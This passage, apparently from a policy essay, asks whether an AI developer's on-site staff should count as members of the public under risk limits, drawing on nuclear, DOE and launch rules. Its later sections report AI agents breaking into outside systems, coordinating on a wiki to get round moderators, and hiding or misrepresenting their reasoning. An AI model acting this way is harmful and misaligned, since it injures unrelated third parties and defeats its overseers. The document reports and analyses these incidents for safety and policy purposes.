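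These answers need some caution because they reflect the rules before the 1995 change. They include a statement that no one in a restricted area is a member of the public, which the 1995 definitions contradict. Unlike the staff's answers, the rule has legal force, so readers shouldn't rely on the old statement. The answers about cases outside restricted areas are more reliable, and the 1995 rule recommended Question 26 as further guidance.

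### The proposed changes of 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation (Executive Order 14300). The agency announced a proposal in response on 1 July 2026. It expects to publish a final rule in December 2026, according to slides from its August public meeting (NRC, 2026). The NRC (2026) said in a press release that the proposal would keep the existing dose limits for the public and workers.

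That is right about the basic figures of 5 rem and 0.1 rem. The NRC proposal also leaves the definitions of "member of the public" and "occupational dose" alone, so the sorting by duties would survive. What would change is how firmly the limits hold:

- A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the total over five years stayed within five times the annual limit. For the main limit, this means up to 10 rem in a year and 25 rem in five years. The licensee would have to authorise this in writing and tell the worker the estimated dose and risks beforehand. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy couldn't take part.
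- A licensee could ask the NRC to approve a limit above 0.1 rem for members of the public. The existing rule already allows this up to 0.5 rem, but the proposed text has no ceiling.
- Licensees would no longer have to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". At present this duty applies below the limits, to workers and the public alike.

The second change includes a separate clause for members of the public who have access to controlled areas. Apart from the NRC's approval, that clause requires only that the dose be "appropriately managed". For other members of the public, the licensee would have to explain why it needs the higher limit, how long it expects to need it and why the limit would still protect them.

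If the NRC adopts the clause and licensees use it, some sites will in practice have a third group of people, who aren't workers but may receive a higher radiation dose than the neighbours. They would still be members of the public under Part 20.

### Accident limits at fuel factories

Part 20 mostly deals with radiation doses from a site's normal operation. The harm that people fear from internal AI models is closer to an accident, so a more useful comparison is the US regulation 10 CFR 70.61, *Performance requirements*, which covers certain plants that handle uranium or plutonium, such as fuel factories. It sets separate thresholds for workers and for people outside the controlled area.

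| Type of accident | Threshold for a worker | Threshold for a person outside the controlled area |
|---|---|---|
| High-consequence: must be "highly unlikely" | 100 rem, or a chemical exposure that could endanger life | 25 rem, 30 milligrams of soluble uranium taken into the body, or a chemical exposure that could cause irreversible or other serious, lasting harm |
| Intermediate-consequence: must be "unlikely" | 25 rem, or a chemical exposure that could cause irreversible or other serious, lasting harm | 5 rem, or a chemical exposure that could cause mild, passing effects |

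The operator starts by listing every credible accident, whether it begins inside the plant or outside, and works out what each one would do to people in both groups. It then adds equipment or procedures until the accident is unlikely enough for its category or its consequences fall below the threshold. Each control that the operator relies on becomes an "item relied on for safety", which it must keep available and working. (There is also a separate intermediate threshold for radioactive releases into the environment, and a separate duty to prevent nuclear chain reactions.)

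The table sets lower dose thresholds for outsiders than for workers. A dose of 25 rem is an intermediate consequence for a worker but a high one for an outsider, so an accident that would give an outsider that dose has to be rarer. The thresholds determine how hard the operator must work to prevent an accident, and they don't permit planned doses below those levels.

The gap between the groups is also much smaller for accidents than for ordinary operation. A worker's accident thresholds are four or five times an outsider's, while a worker's yearly limit is fifty times an outsider's. The comparison is rough because the thresholds and limits serve different purposes, but a smaller gap for accidents makes some sense. A radiation worker can carry a dose meter and stop before reaching 5 rem, but the training helps less in a sudden accident.

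Paragraph (f) deals with people who fit neither column. Every operator under this section must have a controlled area and keep the authority to remove people and property from it. It may let people who aren't workers carry on ongoing activities inside, for example at a facility that has nothing to do with the nuclear material, if it does one of two things:

1. It demonstrates in its safety analysis that the accident risk to those people, at the place where they carry on their activities, stays within the requirements for people outside.
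2. It trains them, makes sure they know the accident risks that its analysis has found, and posts notices telling them where to read the relevant documents. It may then apply the workers' thresholds to them.

Suppose an unrelated company runs a warehouse inside a fuel factory's controlled area, and a credible accident would give everyone there a dose of 30 rem. Under the first option, the accident is intermediate-consequence for the factory's workers but high-consequence for the warehouse staff. It would only have to be unlikely if the workers alone were exposed, but because the warehouse staff are there too, the factory must make it highly unlikely, perhaps by adding a second containment system. If the factory instead trains and informs the warehouse staff, the accident becomes intermediate-consequence for them too, and the factory can omit the second system.

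The warehouse staff would then be in more danger than if the factory had chosen the first option, and they would mainly get information in return. Training might help them escape, but the operator doesn't have to show that it reduces the dose by any particular amount. Paragraph (f) also doesn't require the operator to get their consent, though people who know about a danger can at least look for another job.

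The second option lets the operator use the workers' thresholds only for the accident requirements of this section. The warehouse staff's duties still don't involve exposure, so they don't become radiation workers under Part 20, and in an ordinary year the factory must keep their dose within the public limit of 0.1 rem. The 2026 proposal would not amend Part 70.

### The Department of Energy's co-located worker

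The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns nuclear sites and regulates most of them itself. Some sites hold many separate facilities, so an accident at one facility can put people at another at risk. DOE's standard for analysing such accidents, DOE-STD-3009-2014, represents these people with a "co-located worker", a hypothetical person normally placed 100 metres from the facility where the accident happens.

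Analysts calculate the dose this person would receive without the preventive and protective controls. If it exceeds 100 rem, the facility needs controls that DOE designates as "safety-significant". For a member of the public at the site boundary, the threshold is 25 rem, and the controls must meet the higher "safety-class" standard. There is no numerical threshold for people inside the facility. Analysts judge qualitatively whether an accident could kill them, seriously injure them or expose them to a significant amount of radiation or toxic material.

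DOE's thresholds of 100 and 25 rem match those in the high-consequence row of the NRC's table, but the two agencies have different conditions for applying the less protective 100 rem threshold. An NRC licensee must train and inform an unrelated warehouse worker before it can use 100 rem for her. In a DOE analysis, that threshold applies to her because she is on the site, whatever her job.

DOE classifies people differently for ordinary operation. Jefferson Lab, a DOE laboratory in Virginia, has yearly dose limits of 5 rem for radiological workers and 0.1 rem for general employees. The limit for general employees, who include office workers, is the same as the NRC's yearly limit for members of the public. The lab's own alert levels are lower, at 0.25 rem for radiological workers and 0.01 rem for everyone else.

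So in practice, DOE protects office workers from routine radiation as it would members of the public, but treats them more like other site workers when planning for accidents. One reason might be that a site can keep routine radiation out of the payroll office at little cost, but can't easily move the office out of range of every possible explosion.

### Who counts as the public at a launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States and classifies people separately for each one. Section 401.7 of title 14, in the eCFR's *Organization and Definitions*, defines the "public" for a particular launch as people who aren't involved in supporting it. This includes people inside the launch site, such as visitors, anyone supplying goods or services unrelated to the launch, and "any other operator and its personnel". Even a rocket engineer is therefore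 a member of the public when a different company launches from the next pad.

The public includes a smaller class called "neighboring operations personnel". These are people on the launch site or an adjacent one who have no part in the hazardous operation under way, but who are required to perform safety, security or critical tasks at the site and have been notified of the operation. A guard at the next pad would qualify, and so would a technician who has to watch a pressurised fuel tank there.

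The FAA created the class in December 2020, when it rewrote its licensing rules. Until then, those two people had the same protection as a family on a nearby beach, so a launch could mean clearing the neighbour's site. Clearing it interrupts the neighbour's work and may be dangerous if nobody is left to watch the tank. The FAA therefore decided to let a few people stay and to accept a higher risk for them.

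The limits are in section 450.101 of the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*. A "casualty" is a death or serious injury, and "expected casualties" are the average number per launch if the operator could repeat the same launch many times.

| Group | Expected casualties in the whole group, per launch | Chance of a casualty for any one person, per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Public, excluding neighboring operations personnel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
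| Neighboring operations personnel | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| People supporting the launch | No limit in this section | No limit in this section |

(The group limit for the public also leaves out people in aircraft, for whom the operator must keep planes away from places where falling debris is too likely to hit them.)

The rules allow an individual guard ten times the risk of someone on the beach, but the limit on expected casualties for guards and technicians as a group is only twice the limit for the public. Expected casualties are the sum of each person's chance of becoming a casualty, so if everyone at the neighbouring pad faced the maximum risk of 1 in 100,000, only 0.0002 ÷ 0.00001 = 20 people could stay. If 200 stayed, their average risk could be no more than 0.0002 ÷ 200, or 1 in a million, which is the individual limit for the ordinary public.

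The concession is therefore useful only for small groups. An operator would gain almost nothing by keeping a whole office block in the class, so it has little reason to try. Nothing comparable limits how many people a fuel factory can train under 70.61(f).

One weakness is that the limits apply per launch. A guard on duty for 50 launches a year, each at the maximum, would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000. Someone on the beach for all 50 would face about 1 in 20,000. The FAA wrote the rule for separate flights, so a developer that runs an internal model continuously would first have to decide what counts as a single operation.

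These limits do not protect the launch team, though ordinary workplace law still applies to it. The definition of a "mishap" is broader and includes any death or serious injury associated with the licensed activity, whoever suffers it.

The FAA also limits the risk to some property. For each "critical asset", such as a facility essential to national security, the chance that the launch disables it can't normally exceed 1 in 1,000. This limit can stop a launch even if nobody is in danger. It doesn't cover facilities that support the launch and stand close to the pad, so the operator can put its own equipment at risk.

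### One receptionist under each rule

A hypothetical developer has a fenced site with two buildings more than 100 metres apart. In the main building, researchers test an unreleased model that has access to the doors, lifts and fire-suppression system. The developer employs a receptionist in the lobby of that building. She greets visitors and answers the telephone, but doesn't use the model.

We can apply these rules to her by substituting the danger of serious injury from the model for radiation, and each risky test for a launch. The translation is loose, but it shows which facts about her each rule uses.

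Under Part 20, the receptionist is a member of the public, even if the lobby is inside a restricted area, because her assigned duties don't involve the hazard. But the developer could cite the NRC staff's example of the secretary beside the shielded room and argue that the front desk has to be where it is, that sitting there exposes her to the model, and that the exposure is therefore part of her job.

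Under 70.61(f), the developer can choose which requirements apply to the same person at the same lobby desk. It can show that the risk to her there from an accident meets the requirements for outsiders, or it can train her, tell her what might go wrong and apply the thresholds for workers.

A DOE analyst would classify the receptionist mainly by where her desk is. In the main building she is inside the facility, so no numerical threshold applies to her. If the developer moved reception to the second building, she would become a co-located worker, with a threshold four times as high as that for a person at the fence, even though her duties would be the same.

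Under the launch rules, the receptionist's classification depends on what she has to do during the test. If she only answers the telephone, she isn't supporting the test and is an ordinary member of the public. If the site's normal security depends on her checking badges, and the developer requires her to stay and notifies her of the test, she counts as neighboring operations personnel. That category fits her imperfectly, because the FAA mainly had other companies' staff in mind. Earlier risk standards for US military ranges had a similar category that left out people who did routine administrative or janitorial work, which suggests that a receptionist would need a real security task to qualify.

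She could also lose the protection altogether. If the developer assigned her to keep people out of the building *for the test*, she would arguably be supporting the test and so would not count as a member of the public.

| Rule | Her class | What decides it | Compared with a stranger beyond the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 20.1003 | Member of the public | Her assigned duties | Same yearly limit |
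| 10 CFR 70.61(f), first option | Non-worker in the controlled area | The developer's analysis of the risk at her desk | Same accident thresholds |
| 10 CFR 70.61(f), second option | Non-worker under the workers' thresholds | Training and information | Thresholds four or five times as high |
| DOE accident analysis | Facility worker or co-located worker | Which building she is in | No numerical threshold, or one four times as high |
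| 14 CFR 401.7, answering the telephone | Public | She doesn't support the test | Same limits |
| 14 CFR 401.7, checking badges for the site | Neighboring operations personnel | A required security task and notice of the test | Ten times the individual risk |
| 14 CFR 401.7, guarding the test | Not public | She supports the test | No limit in the launch rule |

Moving her from the developer's payroll to an agency's would not by itself change any of these answers. If anything, it would make her status under the launch rules clearer, because those rules expressly define the public to include people who provide services unrelated to the launch.

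Suppose the developer estimates that one test has a 1 in 200,000 chance of seriously injuring whoever is at the front desk. That is five times the FAA's individual limit for the public but half the limit for neighboring operations personnel. The test can go ahead if the receptionist has to check badges and has been told about the test, provided the group limit also holds, but not if she just answers the telephone. The developer could also send her home for the afternoon, which is roughly how launch operators deal with most people who would otherwise be too close.

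## Should on-site staff be treated as members of the public?

The nuclear and launch rules allow some people on a site to face more danger than a stranger beyond the fence. A limit on internal deployment could do the same to an AI developer's staff, and there are three main views about which of them it should apply to:

- All staff accept a worker's risk, whether they train models or order the stationery.
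- Only involved staff accept it, and everyone else on the site gets the public's protection.
- All staff get the public's protection, including the people who run the model.

Three hypothetical cases can test these views. A researcher runs experiments on an unreleased model. A salesperson works two floors above her and sells the company's released products. A cleaner from an outside firm comes in every evening. The unreleased model can operate the doors, lifts and fire-suppression system, as in the receptionist's building.

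People usually justify a looser risk limit for workers than for the public on the grounds that workers consent to the risk, are paid, informed and trained, have control over the hazard, and are free to leave. Few of these grounds hold for cleaners, and some are weak even for researchers.

### Consent and information

People may choose to take risks that others may not impose on them. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing with involuntary hazards such as electric power. He estimated that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. But he measured what people put up with, which may differ from what they would agree to if asked. Workplace risks are also only partly voluntary, because most people need a job.

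The researcher comes closest to having consented, since she knew the company was building frontier models when she applied. But if she joined in 2024, she didn't agree then to work near whatever models it would build in 2026. The salesperson agreed only to sell software. The cleaner's employer signed the contract with the developer, and the cleaner may not know what the developer does.

American law sets out a detailed procedure for consenting to ride in a spacecraft that no government has certified as safe. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) requires companies that fly people into space to give them written warnings, the content of which depends on each person's role.

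Passengers, whom the rule calls "space flight participants", get the fuller warning. Before taking their money or agreeing to fly them, the operator must describe each known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, in terms that someone without special training can understand. It must also say that there are unknown hazards, disclose the vehicle's safety record and explain that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers can then ask questions aloud. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires the consent they sign to identify the specific vehicle and state that they are on board voluntarily.

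The operator only has to tell the crew about the missing certification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), crew members normally get this notice before they sign an employment contract, and the FAA requires a new notice when someone transfers to a crew position. The company Predesa objected that crew members may lack the background to spot flaws in a design. The FAA replied that the operator only had to tell them that risks exist.

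This rule entitles a passenger to more information than the pilot, although the pilot also gets training. A developer that copied the crew's version could add one sentence to its employment contracts and claim that every employee had consented. The passengers' version is a better template for a limit that depends on consent. Under it, the developer would have to name the AI model, describe what it had done in tests and what it could access, acknowledge that other hazards might exist, and take questions before anyone signed.

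The spaceflight rule doesn't require notice to most people on the ground, because the FAA saw no benefit in warning them about a vehicle they weren't going to board. By that reasoning, anyone who is exposed should be warned, whatever their job. An equivalent rule for AI would also have to inform salespeople and cleaners, because they enter the building that the model can affect.

Even the passengers' version has gaps. The FAA's draft circular *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* advises operators that they need only describe hazards in general terms, so an operator that knows of a problem in a turbo pump can report it as a hazard in the propulsion system. A law firm's article published on Mondaq, *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind*, criticises this level of disclosure as too narrow, particularly for health effects that appear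 months or years later. AI developers would probably want the same latitude to protect trade secrets, but a warning that "the model may affect office systems" would tell a cleaner very little about the risks.

Congress also chose disclosure largely in place of safety standards for passengers. It barred the FAA from regulating a vehicle's design to protect them until there had been a death, serious injury or close call. The rule therefore helps describe what informed consent requires, but it doesn't establish that consent makes any level of risk acceptable.

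### Pay

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that unpleasant jobs must pay more to attract workers, and economists have since looked for the same effect in dangerous jobs. Most early studies found extra pay for danger. *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited* (Dorman and Hagstrom, 1998) controlled more carefully for differences between industries and found this extra pay only among unionised workers. Non-union workers in dangerous jobs often earned less than similar people in safe ones.

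One way to identify hazard pay is to ask whether a person's wages would fall if the danger went away. The cleaner's almost certainly wouldn't, because her firm pays her the same to clean an insurance office. The salesperson earns commission on what she sells. The researcher may be highly paid, but mostly because her skills are scarce, and a company that made its models harmless would still have to outbid its rivals for her.

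The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a broader test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to have risks imposed on us, but a strict version of that right would forbid almost everything, including driving. He therefore allows an exposure if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The researcher's and the salesperson's exposure might pass this test if they own shares in the company. The cleaner gets no part of the developer's profits, and she would get nothing from AI's promised benefits to humanity that her neighbours at home don't also get.

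Compensating staff with shares has a drawback, because the shares' value may depend on the company continuing its work despite the danger. An employee with most of her savings in the company has a reason to underestimate that danger, which makes her consent less reliable.

Hazard pay can give an employer a reason to conceal a hazard. When Congress created a compensation scheme for American nuclear weapons workers in 2000, it found that the weapons programme had for decades put many of them at risk without their knowledge or consent. It listed fears of liability and of demands for hazardous duty pay among the motives. An AI developer that had to pay more to everyone it classified as at risk would face a similar temptation.

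### Training, control and freedom to leave

Training can teach the researcher to recognise odd behaviour and stop a run, or the cleaner to open a jammed door by hand. This lowers the chance of injury, but a competent risk estimate will already include that effect. Suppose training halves the cleaner's risk from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. The developer can compare the lower figure with the limit, but if it also raises the limit because she is trained, it counts the same benefit twice.

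The exception is training that tells people what might happen to them, because this supports consent. 10 CFR 70.61(f) lets a fuel factory apply workers' thresholds to people it has trained and informed, and informing them does more to justify this morally than training them does.

Control over the hazard seems to distinguish the researcher more clearly. She chooses the experiment, sets the model's permissions and can end the run, so some of the danger comes from her own decisions. The salesperson and the cleaner have no influence over those decisions.

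How much control a researcher has over a model depends on how the model works. The FAA decided that people on the ground "control" a spacecraft only if they can steer it in real time. An officer who can destroy a rocket that goes off course, but can't change its path, doesn't count. A researcher who assigns a task to an AI agent and watches it work for several hours may be in a similar position. One Anthropic researcher had even less control, because she lacked a reliable way to stop the model's work. When she asked Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone else's too.

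On-site staff also differ in how easily they can leave. A frontier researcher can usually find other work, though the jobs that suit them best may be at companies with the same hazard, and a work visa or unvested shares can make leaving harder. Even so, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that several AI experts had quit in protest or gone public with their concerns. A salesperson can sell something else. A cleaner could ask her firm for a different building, but she probably has the least savings of the three and the least power to insist.

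None of them can use this freedom to leave unless they know about the risk. Leaving also protects them from only part of it. A researcher who resigns is no longer exposed to accidents in the building, but she is still exposed to a pandemic or a large cyberattack like everyone else. Her decision to stay can therefore justify, at most, the *extra* risk she bears compared with an outsider.

### What AI staff say about the risk

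On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

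The letter is relevant to internal deployment because it is mainly about the automation of AI research, which companies do with their own models. Its signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, not for safer offices, so their signatures aren't evidence that staff feel unsafe at work. But because so many staff asked a government to help make a slowdown possible, it would also be a mistake to assume that they have accepted whatever risk their employer creates.

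*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

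Mills's report can't show how common these views are, because her sources were anonymous and she spoke to people who were worried. Most of the concern she reported was about releasing models. But the people inside the companies were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, which would leave staff working with models the companies considered too dangerous for customers. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

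Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. This matters for consent because executives would be responsible for any warning that staff received, and signed consent is weaker if the person signing has good reason to think the warning understates the hazard.

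Consent is even less plausible when people can't examine the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic had disclosed the model in a risk report, so an attentive salesperson could have learned that it existed. A cleaner would have been less likely to hear about it, and no one outside the company could have tested it.

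People can consent to things they don't fully understand. Space passengers can't inspect the engine, and the form they sign warns them of unknown hazards, but they know which vehicle they will board and that they can stay on the ground. By that standard, the salesperson could consent to an internal model without ever using it, but only if the developer told her that it existed, what systems it could reach and how she could avoid it. The general population can't consent even with full information, because it has no way to decline.

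Engineers know too little about a new rocket mainly because it hasn't flown often, but a model may also mislead the people monitoring it. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it. If that is right, the developer's list of known hazards could omit the most dangerous behaviour, and the researcher would be signing an incomplete list even if everyone at the company was honest with her.

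### Who could accept more risk

The cleaner's case shows that not all staff accept a worker's risk. She hasn't consented, gets no extra pay, has no control over the model and may not know that it exists. The argument that the salesperson accepts the risk is a little stronger because she has shares and better prospects elsewhere, but neither has much to do with a model she doesn't work on. The remaining reason to treat all staff as accepting the risk is that a company can enforce one limit for everyone with a badge more easily than it can sort its staff and keep the list up to date.

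The opposite view, that even the researcher should get the same protection as the public, has two points in its favor. It is odd to let someone accept more of a hazard that nobody understands, and a company can't abuse a higher-risk category if there isn't one. But some dangerous work protects other people. A test pilot takes risks that passengers would otherwise take later, and a researcher who tests a model in an isolated building may discover a flaw that would have hurt thousands. A limit strict enough to rule out that test could make outsiders less safe.

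This favours a looser limit only for involved staff, and only under three conditions. The researcher should know which model she is working with and what it has done, be able to stop it, and be free to refuse the work without losing her job. If the developer can't meet these conditions for a particular model, the researcher should have the same protection as the public while she works near it.

The looser limit should also apply by task rather than by person. NRC rules already treat a nuclear worker as a member of the public once she goes home. Likewise, a researcher who works on one model could count as uninvolved with another model at the same site. Giving the salesperson an account on the internal model shouldn't be enough to lower her protection, because a company could then lower it for all its uninvolved staff just by giving them accounts.

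### Who can claim after an accident

The law also treats employees and outsiders differently when it compensates them for injuries. In the United States, an injured employee normally claims workers' compensation from her employer. She doesn't have to prove the employer was at fault, but she usually gets only her medical costs and part of her lost wages, and in most cases she can't sue the employer for more. An outsider can sue for full damages, including pain and suffering, though she generally has to prove fault.

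The case for giving employees a looser risk limit is weaker because the company could expose them to more danger than outsiders and would often pay them less for the same injury. But workers' compensation pays out more reliably than a lawsuit, and that matters a lot when nobody can explain why a model did what it did.

The cleaner claims compensation from the cleaning firm and may also be able to sue the developer, because it isn't her employer. California courts restrict such suits, but in *Kinsman v. Unocal* (2005) the state's Supreme Court allowed them where the landowner knew or should have known about a concealed hazard, failed to warn the contractor, and the contractor couldn't reasonably have discovered it. The hazard in that case was asbestos. An unannounced model with access to the building's controls might also be a concealed hazard, though no court seems to have considered the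 question.

In some states, a company that hires a contractor can have to compensate the contractor's injured employees itself. A court decision published by Justia describes such a law in Louisiana. A company in that position generally also gains an employer's immunity from suit, so whether a cleaner counts as an outsider or a kind of employee could depend on the state.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States, has a narrower exclusion for workers. Its insurance and government indemnity cover "public liability", which means nearly all legal liability for a nuclear incident. The definition excludes workers' compensation claims only when the employee works both at the site and in connection with the activity where the incident happens. Someone who works at the site on unrelated business doesn't clearly meet the second condition.

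The exclusion also applies only to workers' compensation claims, so a contractor's employee can still bring a public liability claim against a nuclear plant's operator. A pipefitter brought such a claim in *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison* (1994) and lost, because the court held that federal dose limits defined the operator's duty to him and his recorded dose was below them. If courts used AI risk limits in the same way, classifying someone as a worker could weaken her lawsuit as well as her protection.

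US launch law defines "third party" by listing who isn't one. The list in eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions* includes the licence holder, its customers, the contractors of either who are involved in the launch, the crew and the passengers. It doesn't mention the licence holder's ordinary employees. Government employees who work on the launch count as third parties, even though they may be closer to the rocket than anyone else.

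The same section sets different probability thresholds for the losses that determine how much insurance an operator needs. A loss to ordinary outsiders counts if its probability is at least 1 in ten million. A loss to government personnel involved in the launch, or to neighboring operations personnel, counts only if its probability is at least 1 in 100,000, a threshold a hundred times higher.

Here is how the three people would fare if the same wording applied to an AI developer:

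| Person | Usual claim today | Price-Anderson wording | Launch-law wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Compensation from the developer | Compensation claim excluded | Unclear, because the list omits ordinary employees |
| Salesperson | Compensation from the developer | Excluded only if sales work is "in connection with" the model | Unclear for the same reason |
| Contracted cleaner | Compensation from her firm, and possibly a suit against the developer | Suit against the developer covered | Probably a third party, unless cleaning counts as involvement |

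A different federal law, the U.S. Code's *Insurance and indemnification*, covers users of NASA's space vehicles. It defines a third party as any person who may bring a claim against the user for death, injury or loss of property. This definition avoids sorting people by job, but whether on-site staff qualify then depends on whether some other law lets them sue.

Proposals for AI liability borrow from the nuclear system without settling whether on-site staff count as third parties. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes "third party liability" for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, and a cap on total liability would keep the compulsory insurance affordable. Trout suggests that the definition of an occurrence might take account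 of the people affected, but doesn't define "third party" or mention the developer's staff.

This could leave employees worse off than they are now. An employee who can't sue her employer can often sue another company that contributed to her injury, such as the supplier of a faulty door system. If the developer alone were liable for an AI catastrophe, she would lose that claim, and workers' compensation law would still stop her from suing the developer. A legislature could prevent this with one sentence that either treated staff as third parties for this purpose or preserved their claims against other companies.

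The omission also affects prevention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance can be particularly effective against catastrophic accidents that don't involve a product, which seems to include accidents with a model that nobody has bought. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and advise them on safety because the insurers will have to pay for accidents. But an insurer that doesn't pay for injured staff has less reason to check whether they sit somewhere safe.

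### If a catastrophe would kill everyone anyway

Someone who worries mainly that a model will cause extinction or a global pandemic might think it doesn't matter whether on-site staff, such as cleaners, count as members of the public, because either disaster would kill staff and outsiders alike.

The objection is right for that kind of disaster. Let *c* be a person's yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe that threatens everyone equally, and *s* the additional chance for someone on the site. An outsider's risk is *c* and a staff member's is *c + s*. Let *P* be the limit on yearly risk for members of the public and *W* the looser limit for workers. The developer has to keep *c* below *P* to protect outsiders. If *s* is zero, this also keeps the risk to staff below *P*, whether they are classified as workers or as members of the public.

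The classification matters when a staff member's yearly risk, *c + s*, is more than the public's limit, *P*, but no more than the workers' limit, *W*. In the hypothetical accident from the beginning, that risk was about 1 in 13,000, and nearly all of it was *s*. If *P* were 1 in 100,000 and *W* were 1 in 10,000, the work could go ahead with the staff classified as workers but not as members of the public.

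So the objection depends on local accidents being negligible compared with global ones, and nobody has measured either well enough to know. Keeping a model inside the company would tend to increase the local share of the risk, because customers could no longer misuse the model but people in the building would still be exposed to it. Outsiders would also still be at risk, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

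## Where the exposure boundary runs when harm travels over networks

A nuclear site can protect its neighbours with a fence because radiation weakens with distance. The dose rate from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so a source that gives 2 millirem an hour at 10 metres gives 0.5 at 20 metres and 0.02 at 100. Rocket debris doesn't follow this formula, but a rocket carries limited fuel and its wreckage can land only within a certain distance of its path. In both cases, the outsiders in most danger are roughly the ones closest to the hazard. If the operator keeps the risk to those people within the limit, the risk to everyone farther away is within it too.

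Transformer compares ordinary product testing to driving trucks whose engines only work inside a closed arena. Employees might hurt themselves, but the trucks can't hurt anyone outside. An AI model's reach depends on which networks it can connect to, which passwords and access keys it holds or can find, and which people it can persuade to act for it, rather than on a physical boundary. A teacher who runs a website hundreds of miles away may be within reach, while a cleaner who works beside the servers but has no account may not be. Since no outsider is closest to the model in this sense, the developer can't protect everyone by protecting the closest person.

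### Whom the models reached in 2026

Hugging Face itself discovered the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, but it still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, so some of the work fell to people two steps removed from OpenAI.

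At first, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose model was responsible. The blogger Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the break-in to its models on 21 July. A week later, it added that the same models had entered four accounts on four other online services.

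The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. In six runs, all involving the test environment of an outside contractor, Irregular, its model Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that these organisations had almost nothing to do with the tests. One happened to share its name with a fictional target. Another was a security firm that routinely installs newly published software to scan it for malware, and its scanner installed a package that Claude had published. Claude found the third after scanning about 9,000 targets on the internet.

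The earliest of these runs took place in April, and Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them that day, and neither had noticed anything.

In June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where staff found it the next day.

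OpenAI maintains that the agent accessed no personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents entered at least five Australian government websites. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

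Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a security evaluation. The company blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

Some of the affected sites were tiny. DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers then found that OpenAI's agents had been using it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits, and that when the moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made close to 30 edits to a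 chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

| Affected party | Relation to the developer | When it was told | Harm recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's models) | Hosted data that the models were looking for | Detected the break-in itself, and disclosed it on 16 July | Access to internal datasets and credentials, and rebuilding of machines |
| Holders of four accounts on other services (OpenAI's models) | None known | OpenAI was notifying the services in late July | Two accounts read, two used to relay traffic or store data |
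| Company with the same name as a fictional target (Anthropic's model) | None | 27 July or later | Credentials taken, and access to several hundred rows of live data |
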